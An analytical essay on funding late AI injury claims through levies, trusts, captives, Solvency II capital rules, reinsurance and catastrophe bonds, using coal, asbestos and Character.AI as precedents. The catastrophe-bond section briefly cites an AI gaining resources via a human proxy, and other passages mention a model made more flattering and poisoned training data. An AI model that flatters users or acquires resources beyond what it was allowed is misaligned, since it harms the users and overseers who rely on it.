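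The rule may never have had much effect. In November 2025 Scott and Omar wrote to the department about reports that it was failing to enforce the requirement. Bloomberg Government covered their complaint in *DOL Ignoring Biden’s Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025). In March Scott and Omar (2026) wrote again, because the department had pointed only to plans for alternatives. Their evidence was second-hand, but it is consistent with what the department did next. On July 30 the Department of Labor published a proposed rule, *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026), that would revise how much security operators must provide and in what form. WorkCompCentral reports that the proposal would repeal the 100 percent requirement. Public comments closed on September 28.

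A similar rule for AI developers, adopted in 2027, would have to stay in force through five presidential elections before the claim in 2045. A later government could easily stop enforcing a duty to add money in 2035, but it would find it much harder to hand back money that a developer had already paid into a trust for victims. Early deposits are therefore worth more to a late claimant than a schedule of future ones.

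### Britain's levy on today's insurers

The United Kingdom has a different arrangement for people with mesothelioma, the asbestos cancer. Many patients worked for companies that closed long ago and whose insurers nobody can trace. These patients usually received no compensation for their employer's negligence until the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme opened in April 2014. The scheme pays them with money from insurers that sell employers' liability cover today.

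Patients can claim from the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme if an employer negligently exposed them to asbestos at work and they cannot seek damages in the civil courts, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme annual statistics April 2014 to March 2025* (2025). Eligible dependants can also claim. The scheme covers diagnoses since 2012, according to *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme (DMPS) Tariff increases welcomed* (2025), a note by RWK Goodman, a law firm that represents claimants. It pays a fixed tariff instead of assessing each patient's losses, and the government raised the tariff for people diagnosed after November 4, 2025. In the year to April 2025, the average payment was £137,000. By then the scheme had awarded just over £335 million to more than 2,290 people.

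Insurers pay the levy in proportion to their current market share. Timms, the minister responsible, set the total at £24 million in *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Levy 2025-26*. An insurer with 10 percent of the market therefore pays £2.4 million, even if it opened in 2015 and never sold a policy to anyone who used asbestos, while one that sold hundreds of policies to asbestos users in the 1960s and has since left the market pays nothing.

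The levy's big practical advantage is that nobody has to forecast thirty years of claims. The government estimates one year's cost and corrects any error in the next year's levy. For 2015–16 it expected the scheme to cost £31 million but charged insurers only £23.2 million, because it had collected too much the year before, according to the June Hancock Fund's *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Levy 2015/16* (2016). The Manville trust could not correct its estimates this way because it had a fixed sum to share out.

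The levy gives nobody a reason to prevent the harm. This matters little for asbestos, because no levy can change how a shipyard handled insulation in 1965. But an AI levy announced in 2027 would come before most of the harm. Suppose three developers are still in business in 2045, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market, and a fourth has closed after releasing the model that caused the injury. The survivors would pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million of a $10 million award, however careful they had been. The fourth developer would have known since 2027 that its rivals would pay if it closed.

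Levies can also give insurers a financial reason not to look very hard for their own old policies, although all of them benefit when another insurer's policy is found. An insurer with 10 percent of the British market pays about £13,700 towards an average award from the scheme, but it may owe the whole civil claim if it finds in its archive that it insured the patient's employer. An AI scheme with the same design would need an outside body to hold the records of who insured whom.

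Two features that make the British scheme workable would be missing for AI. Asbestos is the main cause of mesothelioma, so the diagnosis is evidence of exposure. Officials running an AI scheme would have to decide which patients AI had injured without such evidence. British insurers, as a group, also collected premiums on the missing policies. If insurers exclude AI throughout the 2030s, those in business in 2045 could fairly object that they had never been paid for the risk. A levy would then have to fall on developers or their customers. It might still raise plenty of money, since the AI industry looks less likely than coal to shrink.

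### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Frontier developers that are rich in 2026 may not be able to pay claims decades later. The Department of Labor also relied on the size of coal companies, and one well-funded AI company has already failed. Character.AI, which let users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, was once valued at more than $1 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's article puts more weight on high development costs, so the company might have failed even if nobody had sued it.

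The best-known injury claims had mostly been resolved by then. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle lawsuits by families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. Google, a co-defendant that had rehired Character.AI's founders, had far more money. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism that the amount was undisclosed. Jones (2026) writes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that one of the cases, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, ended in a settlement and dismissal in October.

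Users who discover an injury later will be in a much weaker position. Character.ai asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under such an order, the buyer gets the business and most of the old claims stay with the bankrupt company, which has only the sale price to pay them. The contract that the opening bidder signed in November specifically required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

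The same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the auction on December 1. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), put the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney bid another $20 million in cash, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The combined $44.7 million in cash is less than the company's debts, even before legal and banking fees. The company's announcement described no fund for users whose injuries appear later. In early December the court had not yet approved either sale, so the judge could still change the terms. A hearing was due on December 7 and 8.

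Such an order might not bind someone who falls ill in 2045. A person who doesn't yet know of an injury can't object at a hearing in 2026, and American courts are reluctant to cancel the claims of people who had no meaningful notice. But a claimant who wins that argument might still collect nothing. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the buyer was incorporated on November 13, the day before Character.AI chose it as opening bidder, and that the company asked the court to keep its financial backer's name confidential.

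Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the bankrupt company's sale of users' private chats. About 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. Under the deal announced in December, no accounts or data of users under 18 will pass to the buyer. This protects their privacy, but if the company deletes the chats when it closes, a former child user will lose the evidence they would need to prove an injury twenty years later. A neutral custodian could keep sealed copies for the users, although storing intimate conversations for decades has its own risks.

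Character.AI's fate shows how quickly a valuation can disappear, but it is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic or OpenAI are to fail, because Character.AI was much smaller. Even a billion-dollar company may leave late claimants only a share of what its assets fetch at auction.

### Three ways to hold the money in place

While it is still rich, a developer could set aside money, or secure someone else's promise to pay, in a way it can't later undo. The main options are collateral from a third party, a trust fund and a captive insurer with outside investors. To compare their costs, suppose a developer expects its 2027 model to lead to 100 damages awards of $10 million each in 2045, a total of $1 billion. The fees and investment returns below are also assumptions, because no market yet exists to set them for AI.

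Third-party collateral is usually a surety bond or a letter of credit. A surety company or bank promises to pay if the developer can't, and charges an annual fee. At 2 percent of a $1 billion guarantee, the fee would be $20 million a year, or $360 million by 2045. The developer keeps the use of its cash, but still has to pay the claims itself if it survives. The issuer may refuse to renew the guarantee when the developer gets into trouble, so late claimants are protected only if a regulator can then collect the full sum. An issuer that accepted this term would probably demand collateral from the developer.

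Coal mining shows why the promise has to come from someone other than the company. American mining companies must also guarantee that they will restore the land they dig up, and regulators let some of them "self-bond", or back the guarantee with only their own finances. A self-bond is worth least when the company is bankrupt, which is the only time it is needed. According to EPOnline's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018), regulators held about $10.2 billion in bonds of all kinds for land restoration, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended ending self-bonding.

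A ring-fenced trust holds actual money. Owners of American nuclear power plants build up such a fund while a reactor runs and can spend it only on dismantling the reactor. If the AI developer's trust earned 5 percent a year, it would need about $416 million in 2027 to reach $1 billion in 2045. The developer would get back whatever claimants didn't need, so it would still gain from making its model safer. But a reactor is certain to be dismantled, at a cost engineers can estimate, and it earns money for decades while its fund fills up. A model may be obsolete within two years, so the developer would have to pay most of the money early, perhaps through a small charge on each use of the model.

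A captive could hold the same $416 million and add money from outside investors, who would lose it if claims were higher than expected. If they added $200 million, the captive would have about $1.5 billion by 2045 at the same 5 percent return. Investors who wanted 12 percent would need a further 7 percent from the developer, about $14 million in the first year. They would also have a reason to watch the developer's safety record and its finances. However, the parent controls an ordinary captive and may be able to withdraw money as dividends or borrow it, so a regulator or a director appointed by the investors would need the power to refuse.

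| Arrangement | Cost to the developer | Available in 2045 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party collateral | $20 million a year | $1 billion | The issuer may refuse to renew |
| Ring-fenced trust | $416 million in 2027, refundable if unused | $1 billion | Nobody adds more if the estimate was too low |
| Captive with outside capital | $416 million in 2027, plus about $14 million a year | $1.5 billion | The parent may take the money back |

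The serious objection to all three is that the $1 billion is a guess. If no claims arrive, the trust returns the money with interest, but the developer has lost the use of it for 18 years. A company that could have earned 15 percent a year on $416 million would have had about $5.1 billion by 2045, five times what the trust returns. Some of the $416 million might have gone into safety research. If there are 1,000 awards instead of 100, the developer has still forgone those returns, and its victims receive only 10 percent of what they were awarded.

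But the 15 percent figure overstates the loss. Businesses that promise such returns often fail, and a claimant in 2045 shouldn't have to share that risk without being asked. The guess can also start low and rise as evidence comes in, if someone reviews it regularly, which the Department of Labor failed to do for coal. Raising the deposit is easiest while the developer is profitable. If the regulator waits until researchers have confirmed the harm, the developer may no longer be able to pay, or demanding the money may bankrupt it.

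The richest developers could afford the deposit. A deposit of $416 million is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's $131 billion in cash, and even ten times as much would be around 3 percent. But for a company the size of Character.AI, $416 million would be several times what its whole business fetched at auction. Requiring the full deposit would keep such companies out of the market, while giving them a discount would leave the largest shortfall at the companies most likely to fail. Scaling the deposit to each model's use would help, since a model with few users can injure only a limited number of people, but a small company whose product became popular with children could still owe far more than it had.

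## What capital rules require for late and correlated losses

When an insurer sells a policy in 2027 and may have to pay claims on it in 2045, supervisors decide how much money the insurer must hold in the meantime. The European Union's Solvency II rules have applied since January 2016, and the United Kingdom has its own version. American states use different formulas, but European reinsurers and Lloyd's of London back many American liability policies, so the European rules affect what coverage frontier developers can buy.

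Capital rules suit losses that come quickly and independently of one another. They can require an insurer to hold almost no capital for a late loss that hits many policies together. Holding enough to pay every claim in full could cost the insurer more than the policies would ever pay out.

### Reserves, the risk margin and the worst year in 200

Solvency II requires an insurer to hold three amounts:

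- The best estimate is the reserve for future claims. The insurer averages all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, and discounts the result for the interest it will earn before it pays. A 1 percent chance of owing $100 million in 2045 has an average cost of $1 million. At 3 percent interest, that takes about $590,000 in 2027.
- The risk margin is an addition to the reserve. It pays for the capital that someone must hold behind the policies until the insurer has settled the last claim.
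- The Solvency Capital Requirement is the capital itself. The insurer must have enough to absorb its losses over the next 12 months with a probability of 99.5 percent, which means in all but the worst year in 200.

The best estimate should in principle include disasters that have never happened, but someone has to think of them and guess how likely they are. Asbestos forecasters had much better data than AI insurers have, and they still guessed far too low.

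The risk margin exists because an insurer may fail or want to leave the business. Another company would then have to take over its policies, as Berkshire Hathaway took over the Equitas claims, and its investors would want a return on the money they tied up. EIOPA's *Calculation of the risk margin*, from the rulebook of the EU's insurance authority, gives the formula:

RM = CoC × Σ SCR(t) / (1 + r(t+1))^(t+1)

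SCR(t) is the capital requirement after t years, and r(t+1) is the risk-free interest rate for a payment t+1 years away. The sum runs over every future year, starting with t = 0. CoC is the cost-of-capital rate, the return investors want on top of the risk-free rate. Article 39 in EIOPA's *Cost-of-Capital rate* sets CoC at 6 percent.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) will lower that rate to 4.75 percent and reduce the weight of capital in later years. It multiplies the capital requirement after t years by 0.96 to the power t, but never by less than 50 percent. Capital held in 2045 against a policy from 2027 would therefore count at half its amount. The final version is Delegated Regulation 2026/269, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation*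 (2026). The EU published it on February 18, 2026, and it applies from January 30, 2027, according to MLex's *EU rules to spur equity funding from Jan 30, 2027, published* (2026). The UK lowered its rate to 4 percent at the end of 2023. It reduces the weight of later capital only for life insurance, so the reduction doesn't lower the margin on a liability policy.

The EU added the taper to reflect how risks depend on time and to lower the margin on long-term liabilities, according to EIOPA's *Final Report on RTS on simplified calculation of the risk margin* (2026). The Commission also hopes that insurers will invest the freed capital in European businesses. The taper makes some sense because losses that emerge early often leave less to go wrong later, but latent AI harm may not follow that pattern. Eighteen years without claims after a model's release could mean that the model was safe, or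 that nobody had yet connected the injuries to it.

The type of policy also determines how much of this burden an insurer carries. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), an insurer must count an obligation from the day it becomes a party to the contract or the day cover begins, whichever comes first. An insurer that sells an occurrence policy in 2032 therefore needs a reserve and a margin for claims in 2045. An insurer that sells one year of claims-made cover needs neither for claims made under later policies it hasn't sold. Capital rules therefore give insurers another reason to prefer claims-made cover, even though it protects late claimants least.

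### One hundred policies and one hidden defect

Suppose an insurer sells 100 AI liability policies, each with a limit of $100 million, so it could owe at most $10 billion. Each policy has a 1 percent chance of a full loss within the next 30 years and otherwise pays nothing. The expected total loss is $100 million.

If the policies are independent, the insurer has about a 37 percent chance of no losses and the same chance of exactly one. The chance of three or fewer losses is 98.2 percent, and the chance of four or fewer is 99.7 percent. The 99.5th percentile is therefore four losses, so $400 million meets the standard.

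Now suppose that all 100 customers use the same model, and that only a hidden defect in it can cause a claim. There is a 99 percent chance that nobody claims and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the 99.5th percentile loss is $10 billion.

These figures cover the whole 30 years, whereas Solvency II capital requirements are based on losses over one year. If the defect is equally likely to come to light in any of the 30 years, the chance that it does so in a particular year is about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,000. A capital requirement based on the worst year in 200 therefore doesn't cover it. If the policies are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a given year is about 3.3 percent, so the insurer must hold enough capital to cover one loss.

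| Portfolio | Expected loss over 30 years | 1-in-200 loss, to final settlement | 1-in-200 loss, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent policies | $100 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| 100 policies on one model | $100 million | $10 billion | $0 |

On the one-year measure, the far more dangerous portfolio needs less capital than the safer one.

Under the actual rules, many insurers would have to hold some capital against this risk, because they use a standard formula that charges a percentage of premiums and reserves. But premiums and reserves based on an expected loss of $100 million would produce a requirement that is only a small fraction of $10 billion.

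The one-year test has to allow for bad news as well as claims. Suppose that before the defect comes to light, a study always appears that raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to 5 percent. For the original 1 percent to be right, the study must have a 20 percent chance of appearing during the 30 years, or about 0.67 percent a year. That is more likely than 1 in 200, so the test includes it. The study would raise the best estimate from $100 million to $500 million before discounting, and the insurer would need $400 million of capital to absorb the increase. This is better than holding no capital, and it rewards insurers for following research, but it still leaves the insurer about $9.5 billion short if the defect turns out to be real.

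The argument for a one-year horizon is that an insurer can respond to bad news by raising capital, buying reinsurance or selling the policies, with the risk margin compensating the buyer. All of these are easier when the bad news affects only one insurer. If a study in 2038 implicated a model that half the economy had used, every insurer with old AI policies would be looking for capital and reinsurance at the same time.

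### How Lloyd's measures the same risk

Lloyd's of London uses a longer horizon, basing its syndicates' capital on a 1-in-200 loss measured to final settlement. It would therefore treat the portfolio that depends on one model as a potential $10 billion loss. Lloyd's has good reason to look that far ahead, because its syndicates once passed asbestos claims on to later members.

Even with a longer horizon, a small change in the estimated chance of a loss can eliminate the capital requirement under the 1-in-200 standard. If the insurer estimates the chance of the defect at 1 percent, the requirement is $10 billion, but at 0.4 percent it is zero, although the expected loss falls only from $100 million to $40 million. Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.4 percent chance for a kind of harm that has never occurred, and the insurer has a strong financial reason to prefer the lower estimate.

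In 2022 Lloyd's introduced a limit that catches some of these cases, to protect the central fund that pays claims when a member cannot. Under the guidance, a syndicate's 1-in-500 claims may not exceed 135 percent of its 1-in-200 claims, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd’s restricts syndicate tail risk to limit central fund exposure* (2022). A portfolio with a 0.4 percent chance of losing $10 billion would fail, because its 1-in-500 loss is $10 billion and its 1-in-200 loss is zero. One with a 0.1 percent chance would pass. A large syndicate with enough hurricane business might also pass, because the limit compares total claims, and a big 1-in-200 hurricane loss leaves room for an AI loss above it.

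### What 30 years of capital would cost

To be sure of paying in full, an insurer would need $9.9 billion of capital on top of the expected loss of $100 million. If it held that capital for 30 years, investors would want $594 million a year above the risk-free return, at the present rate of 6 percent. Discounted at 3 percent a year, 30 such payments, each made at the end of the year, are worth about $11.6 billion today.

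The margin alone is therefore larger than the $10 billion of cover. Each customer would have to pay $116 million for a policy that could never pay out more than $100 million, and would do better to put $100 million in government bonds. The independent portfolio needs $300 million of capital above the expected loss, so the same calculation gives a margin of $353 million, or about $3.5 million per policy.

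Under the new European rules, the 4.75 percent rate alone would lower the margin to $9.2 billion, and the taper reduces it to $6.2 billion. The margin falls further if the insurer can release capital gradually as the remaining risk shrinks. The last column below assumes that capital declines by an equal amount each year and reaches zero after 30 years.

| Rules | Margin if capital stays at $9.9 billion | Margin if capital declines evenly |
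|---|---|---|
| EU until January 29, 2027: 6 percent | $11.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| UK since the end of 2023: 4 percent | $7.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| EU from January 30, 2027: 4.75 percent with taper | $6.2 billion | $4.1 billion |

Even the lowest figure is $41 million per policy, for a customer whose expected loss is $1 million. A regulator could lower the cost-of-capital rate again, but that would change only how much the insurer has to set aside. The insurer would presumably have to raise premiums to pay investors who still wanted 6 percent.

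The example exaggerates the cost in some respects. An insurer rarely needs to keep capital for only one risk, and it could buy reinsurance for part of the loss. A 1-in-200 requirement might also end before year 30. After about 15 years without a failure, the remaining chance is below 0.5 percent, so even a test that covers the period to final settlement would let the insurer release all the capital. That would cut the cost but leave only the small reserve for a claimant in 2045. The example may also understate the cost, because it assumes that the insurer knows the 1 percent figure and that no customer's loss, including legal costs, can exceed its policy limit.

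The example also differs from the law in a more basic way. The official formula uses the one-year capital requirement projected into the future, not the $9.9 billion that would cover every claim to final settlement. An insurer whose one-year requirement is zero would therefore have a risk margin of zero. Security for late claimants would cost $11.6 billion, but the formula does not require the insurer to provide it.

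### What supervisors add to the formula

Because the standard formula misses some risks, supervisors also require every insurer under these rules to write an own risk and solvency assessment, which covers whatever might threaten it. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, expects this assessment to include reverse stress tests, in which the insurer starts from its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it.

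This approach suits late AI harm better than a percentile does, because nobody has to agree on a probability. The insurer can ask how many of its policies would have to pay if one model proved harmful. Many insurers could not answer that today. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit inside conventional policies that were not designed for them, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), as reported by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The study was led by a company that sells AI insurance, with co-authors from insurers, AI developers and universities. It adds that no one systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies or data sources.

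Supervisors also set their own scenarios. In May 2026 the PRA ran a three-week simulation in which insurers had to respond to events as they unfolded (KPMG, 2026). It covered 25 large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, which together account for more than 80 percent of British general insurance business. The simulated events were a fall in financial markets, a ransomware attack on manufacturers and a series of natural catastrophes. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), no insurer fell below its capital requirement. The market fall did the most damage, cutting the sector's capital from 183 to 158 percent of the requirement.

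Reinsurance reduced the insurers' gross losses by about 72 percent, so the results depended heavily on other companies paying. No single reinsurer took on more than 10 percent of the gross losses from any event, which is more reassuring for hurricane losses than for AI losses. If reinsurers exclude AI claims, the insurer bears the full $10 billion loss instead of the $2.8 billion that would remain after a 72 percent reduction. For a late claim, the reinsurer must also still be in business in 2045.

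The ransomware attack is the scenario in the exercise most like a shared AI failure. Its gross losses were fairly modest, but its net losses were in the same range as those of the natural catastrophes, so reinsurance must have absorbed a smaller share. Estimates varied widely and relied on professional judgement, partly because insurers knew little about which technology their customers depended on. *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) also reports that the PRA flagged weaknesses in cyber data. Insurers have sold cyber cover since the 1990s and have less experience with AI, so their estimates for AI are unlikely to be better.

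No supervisor appears to have set a scenario for AI liability claims by early December 2026. The Bank of England has come closest, though in a different kind of test. Its current exercise on private markets includes a fall in AI companies' valuations and a slowdown in AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank was also considering turmoil caused by AI for its next system-wide exercise, but had not decided as of October. The concerns under discussion were share prices, cyberattacks and trading agents that all sell at once. An insurer could pass a test on all of these without knowing what it might owe under its old liability policies. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029.

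Trout and colleagues urge the PRA, Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission AI catastrophe scenarios. The US office could do so quite easily, since it already has insurers model a terrorist attack each year and could choose one that involves AI. They also want the scenarios to include estimates of the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss. Those estimates would help with a sudden disaster, but the defect in the example has a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 and would not appear in either. A scenario for late harm would have to assume that the defect exists. It might start with researchers in 2038 linking a model from 2027 to a psychological injury. Insurers would then report which of their old policies would pay, what they had reserved, and which of their reinsurers still existed.

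### Why one model can affect so many policies

Three providers account for over 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault at one of them could reach a large share of the businesses that use AI. CSIS compares the result to terrorism or a pandemic.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) checked 55 AI-related threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the products covered the combined losses that one provider's failure would cause across many insurers' customers. The paper argues that such a failure is harder to reinsure than a hurricane. A reinsurer can tie its cover to a named storm and estimate the damage from wind speed, whereas a model's behaviour may worsen with no outside event to mark the date and no scale to measure it. The paper also finds the risk uneconomic to cover, because customers would not pay a premium that reflected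 the maximum loss. The $116 million price for $100 million of cover illustrates the problem.

Adding customers does not help as it would with ordinary risks. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025), a mathematical treatment of such pools, represents accumulation as one extra, heavy-tailed loss to the portfolio, because mapping every link between customers may be infeasible. In its analysis, an insurer facing accumulation needs more policyholders before pooling works. Adding policyholders helps only if they bring in premiums faster than they add to the shared loss. A hundred more customers of the same defective AI model would double the $10 billion loss.

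AI failures may spread less widely than this. Trout and colleagues say that providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. They also argue that companies rebuild much of their AI software every few months, so hidden faults have less time to build up than with toxic products such as asbestos.

Both points are persuasive for outages and security flaws. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more flattering, users complained, and the company withdrew the change within about a week. But a backup helps only if someone notices that the main system has failed. A slow psychological injury would not alert anyone, and replacing the model in 2033 would not undo harm that began in 2032. Frequent replacement limits how long people use any one version, but it protects them less if successive versions share the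 harmful trait, which could easily happen if users like it.

### How reinsurers limit what they could lose

Reinsurers worry more about total losses across many policies than about the size of any one loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* reports the view of Aon's Kevin Kalinich that insurers may manage a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. According to the paper, reinsurers could either cover such a failure explicitly, with a limit on the total, as they do for named storms, or exclude it and make insurers buy separate cover.

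Through aiSure, Munich Re already manages the problem on a small scale. A company that sells an AI product guarantees its performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The premium rises with use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reports let Munich Re spot a cluster of failures early. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* credits these features with containing the exposure to each customer, but not with solving the problem for the market. A thousand guarantees of $10 million each would still add up to $10 billion. The reports would also be little help with injuries nobody had yet noticed.

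Insurers still rely mainly on exclusions and low limits, which Trout and colleagues call blunt but effective. If the insurer in the example cut each policy from $100 million to $10 million, its worst case would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion, and its capital cost would fall too. But each policy would then cover only one award of the size in the running example. Losses above the limit would fall back on the developer or deployer, which may no longer exist in 2045.

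A cap on the total cover that an insurer sells for any one model would not change the limits on individual policies. Suppose the insurer spreads its 100 policies of $100 million over several models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a defect. The expected loss is $100 million however many models there are.

| How the policies are spread | 1-in-200 loss, to final settlement |
|---|---|
| All on one model | $10 billion |
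| 33 or 34 on each of three models | $3.4 billion |
| Ten on each of ten models | $1 billion |
| One on each of 100 models | $400 million |

Most of the benefit of spreading coverage across models comes from the first few, which helps because insurers have few frontier models to choose from. With three providers holding most of the market, an insurer might cut its capital requirement by about two-thirds. It would also have to know which model each customer used and what happened when the customer switched, and keep those records until the last claim.

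The calculation depends on the models failing independently, but some faults would affect several providers at once. Trout and colleagues cite examples such as poisoned training data, attacks that work on every model, and flaws in the standards that AI agents use to communicate. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

A change in the law, like the one that created Superfund liability, could also raise losses on every AI policy, whichever model the customer used, so a cap per model would not address this risk. Trout and colleagues note that American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed legal doctrine in ways insurers had not predicted.

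### Using the same capital for other risks

The insurance industry has enough money to pay a $10 billion loss. Lloyd's noted alongside *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test highlights the resilience* (2026) that its market alone took in £34.7 billion in premiums in the first half of 2026. AI cover is expensive in the example because the insurer keeps $9.9 billion idle for 30 years in case of one event. A large reinsurer would also use that capital to insure against hurricanes, earthquakes and plane crashes, and the premiums for each risk would cover a share of the cost.

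Suppose the reinsurer already needs $9.9 billion for a hurricane that has a 1 percent chance in any year. The chance that the hurricane and the AI defect strike in the same year is about 1 in 300,000, so the reinsurer could add the AI policies with hardly any new capital and charge the customers far less than $116 million each. This is the best argument that reinsurers could offer much more AI cover than they do. It applies even if a single loss would hit every AI policy at once, provided that the AI business stays small compared with the rest.

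Trout and colleagues believe that large businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers pooled their incident data and built shared models of accumulation. Trout's company would profit from such a market. The forecast is still plausible, but only for losses that surface quickly.

Sharing capital also gives a late claimant weaker security than the single-year calculation suggests. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such hurricane is 26 percent. The reinsurer would spend the $9.9 billion on hurricane claims and have to replace it before the AI policies were safe again. After an ordinary disaster, reinsurers can usually do this within a few years, because prices rise and shareholders and outside investors put in new money. Investors would be much less willing to do so if the reinsurer also had thousands of old AI policies whose cost nobody could estimate.

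## Catastrophe bonds for AI risk

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) puts the capital of the world's reinsurers at a little under $600 billion and the money in hedge funds, private equity and similar investments at about $16.3 trillion. A catastrophe bond gives an insurer or company access to that larger pool. Investors put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs.

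Two groups of authors proposed catastrophe bonds for AI developers in 2026, though nobody appears to have sold one by early December. The bonds could pay for a sudden disaster. They are much less suited to late claims, because they usually last two to five years and the claim in the running example comes 18 years after the model's release.

### How the money moves

Insurers turned to catastrophe bonds in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake left them short of reinsurance. The market had grown to $64.5 billion by early 2026, according to the *Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Dashboard* from Artemis, a trade publication that tracks the market. Nearly all the bonds cover natural disasters.

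Suppose an AI developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. The developer, called the sponsor, signs a contract with a special-purpose company that exists only for this deal. The company sells $100 million of bonds and holds the proceeds as collateral in a trust account, usually invested in US Treasury bills or something equally safe. The developer pays a premium of, say, $12 million a year. Investors receive that premium plus the interest on the collateral. People in the market often call the premium alone the coupon, so this bond has a 12 percent coupon.

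If the trigger event occurs within the three years, the trust pays the developer up to $100 million and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond matures. The Chicago Fed notes that full collateral removes the risk of a reinsurer failing to pay. It also ties up a dollar of investors' money for each dollar of cover, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back many risks.

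If a disaster's cost is still unknown when the bond is due to mature, the sponsor can extend the maturity and keep the collateral in the trust, usually for an extra fee. Investors call this trapped collateral. New events during the extension don't count, according to Artemis' *extension period*. After Hurricane Ian, the insurer Allstate extended the maturity of $37.5 million of its bonds by three years, to June 2026, Artemis reported.

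### What would make an AI bond pay

A bond could pay when courts award damages against the developer. This is the most accurate trigger, because the payout follows what the developer owes, but it is also the slowest, because a lawsuit over an AI model could take years. Even property bonds that follow an insurer's actual losses take time to settle. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, investors in such bonds faced weeks of uncertainty, according to The Wall Street Journal, while the sponsor of another kind of bond could quickly say whether it would pay.

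A bond triggered by a measured event pays out much faster. In 2024 the reinsurer Hannover Re sponsored one whose payout depends on how long a major American cloud provider's service is down. Liability is harder to measure. When the Californian electricity company PG&E wanted a bond to cover its potential liability for wildfire damage, Artemis observed that it is easy enough to establish when and how widely a fire burns, but not who is liable. AI adds problems of definition. One suggested trigger is an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, but a reader of AI Frontiers asked what would happen if the account were in the name of a person acting for the AI.

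The third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. This avoids having to decide which developer was responsible, but someone must still decide which losses AI caused. The choice of who counts the losses can also lead to a lawsuit. The reinsurer Aeolus and funds linked to Credit Suisse had a similar contract and disagreed over whether the agreed reporting service had reported a large enough loss from Typhoon Jebi. Aeolus lost in the Supreme Court of Bermuda and had to return $20 million of collateral, as The Insurer's *Credit Suisse wins $20mn Aeolus Jebi cat swap dispute* reports.

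| Trigger | Speed | Match with what the developer owes | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court awards | Years | Close | Whether the bond covers this kind of award |
| Measured event | Days or weeks | Poor | Whether the event meets the definition |
| Industry-wide losses | Months or years | Moderate to poor | Which losses AI caused, and who counts them |

### Reti and Weil's proposal

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil set out their plan in AI Frontiers in January 2026. Reti runs a start-up that works on measuring AI risk, so the company could gain from such a market.

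Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that depends on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would rate developers' safety practices much as credit agencies rate borrowers, using tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. Reti and Weil expect experiments with all three triggers, and suggest combining two of them so that a measured technical failure would move the collateral into escrow and a court finding of liability would release it.

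Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. The coupon is that 2 percent plus a "risk multiple" of four to six times as much, which gives 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $357 million of cover at 14 percent or $500 million at 10 percent. After rounding, this matches Reti and Weil's range of $350 million to $500 million.

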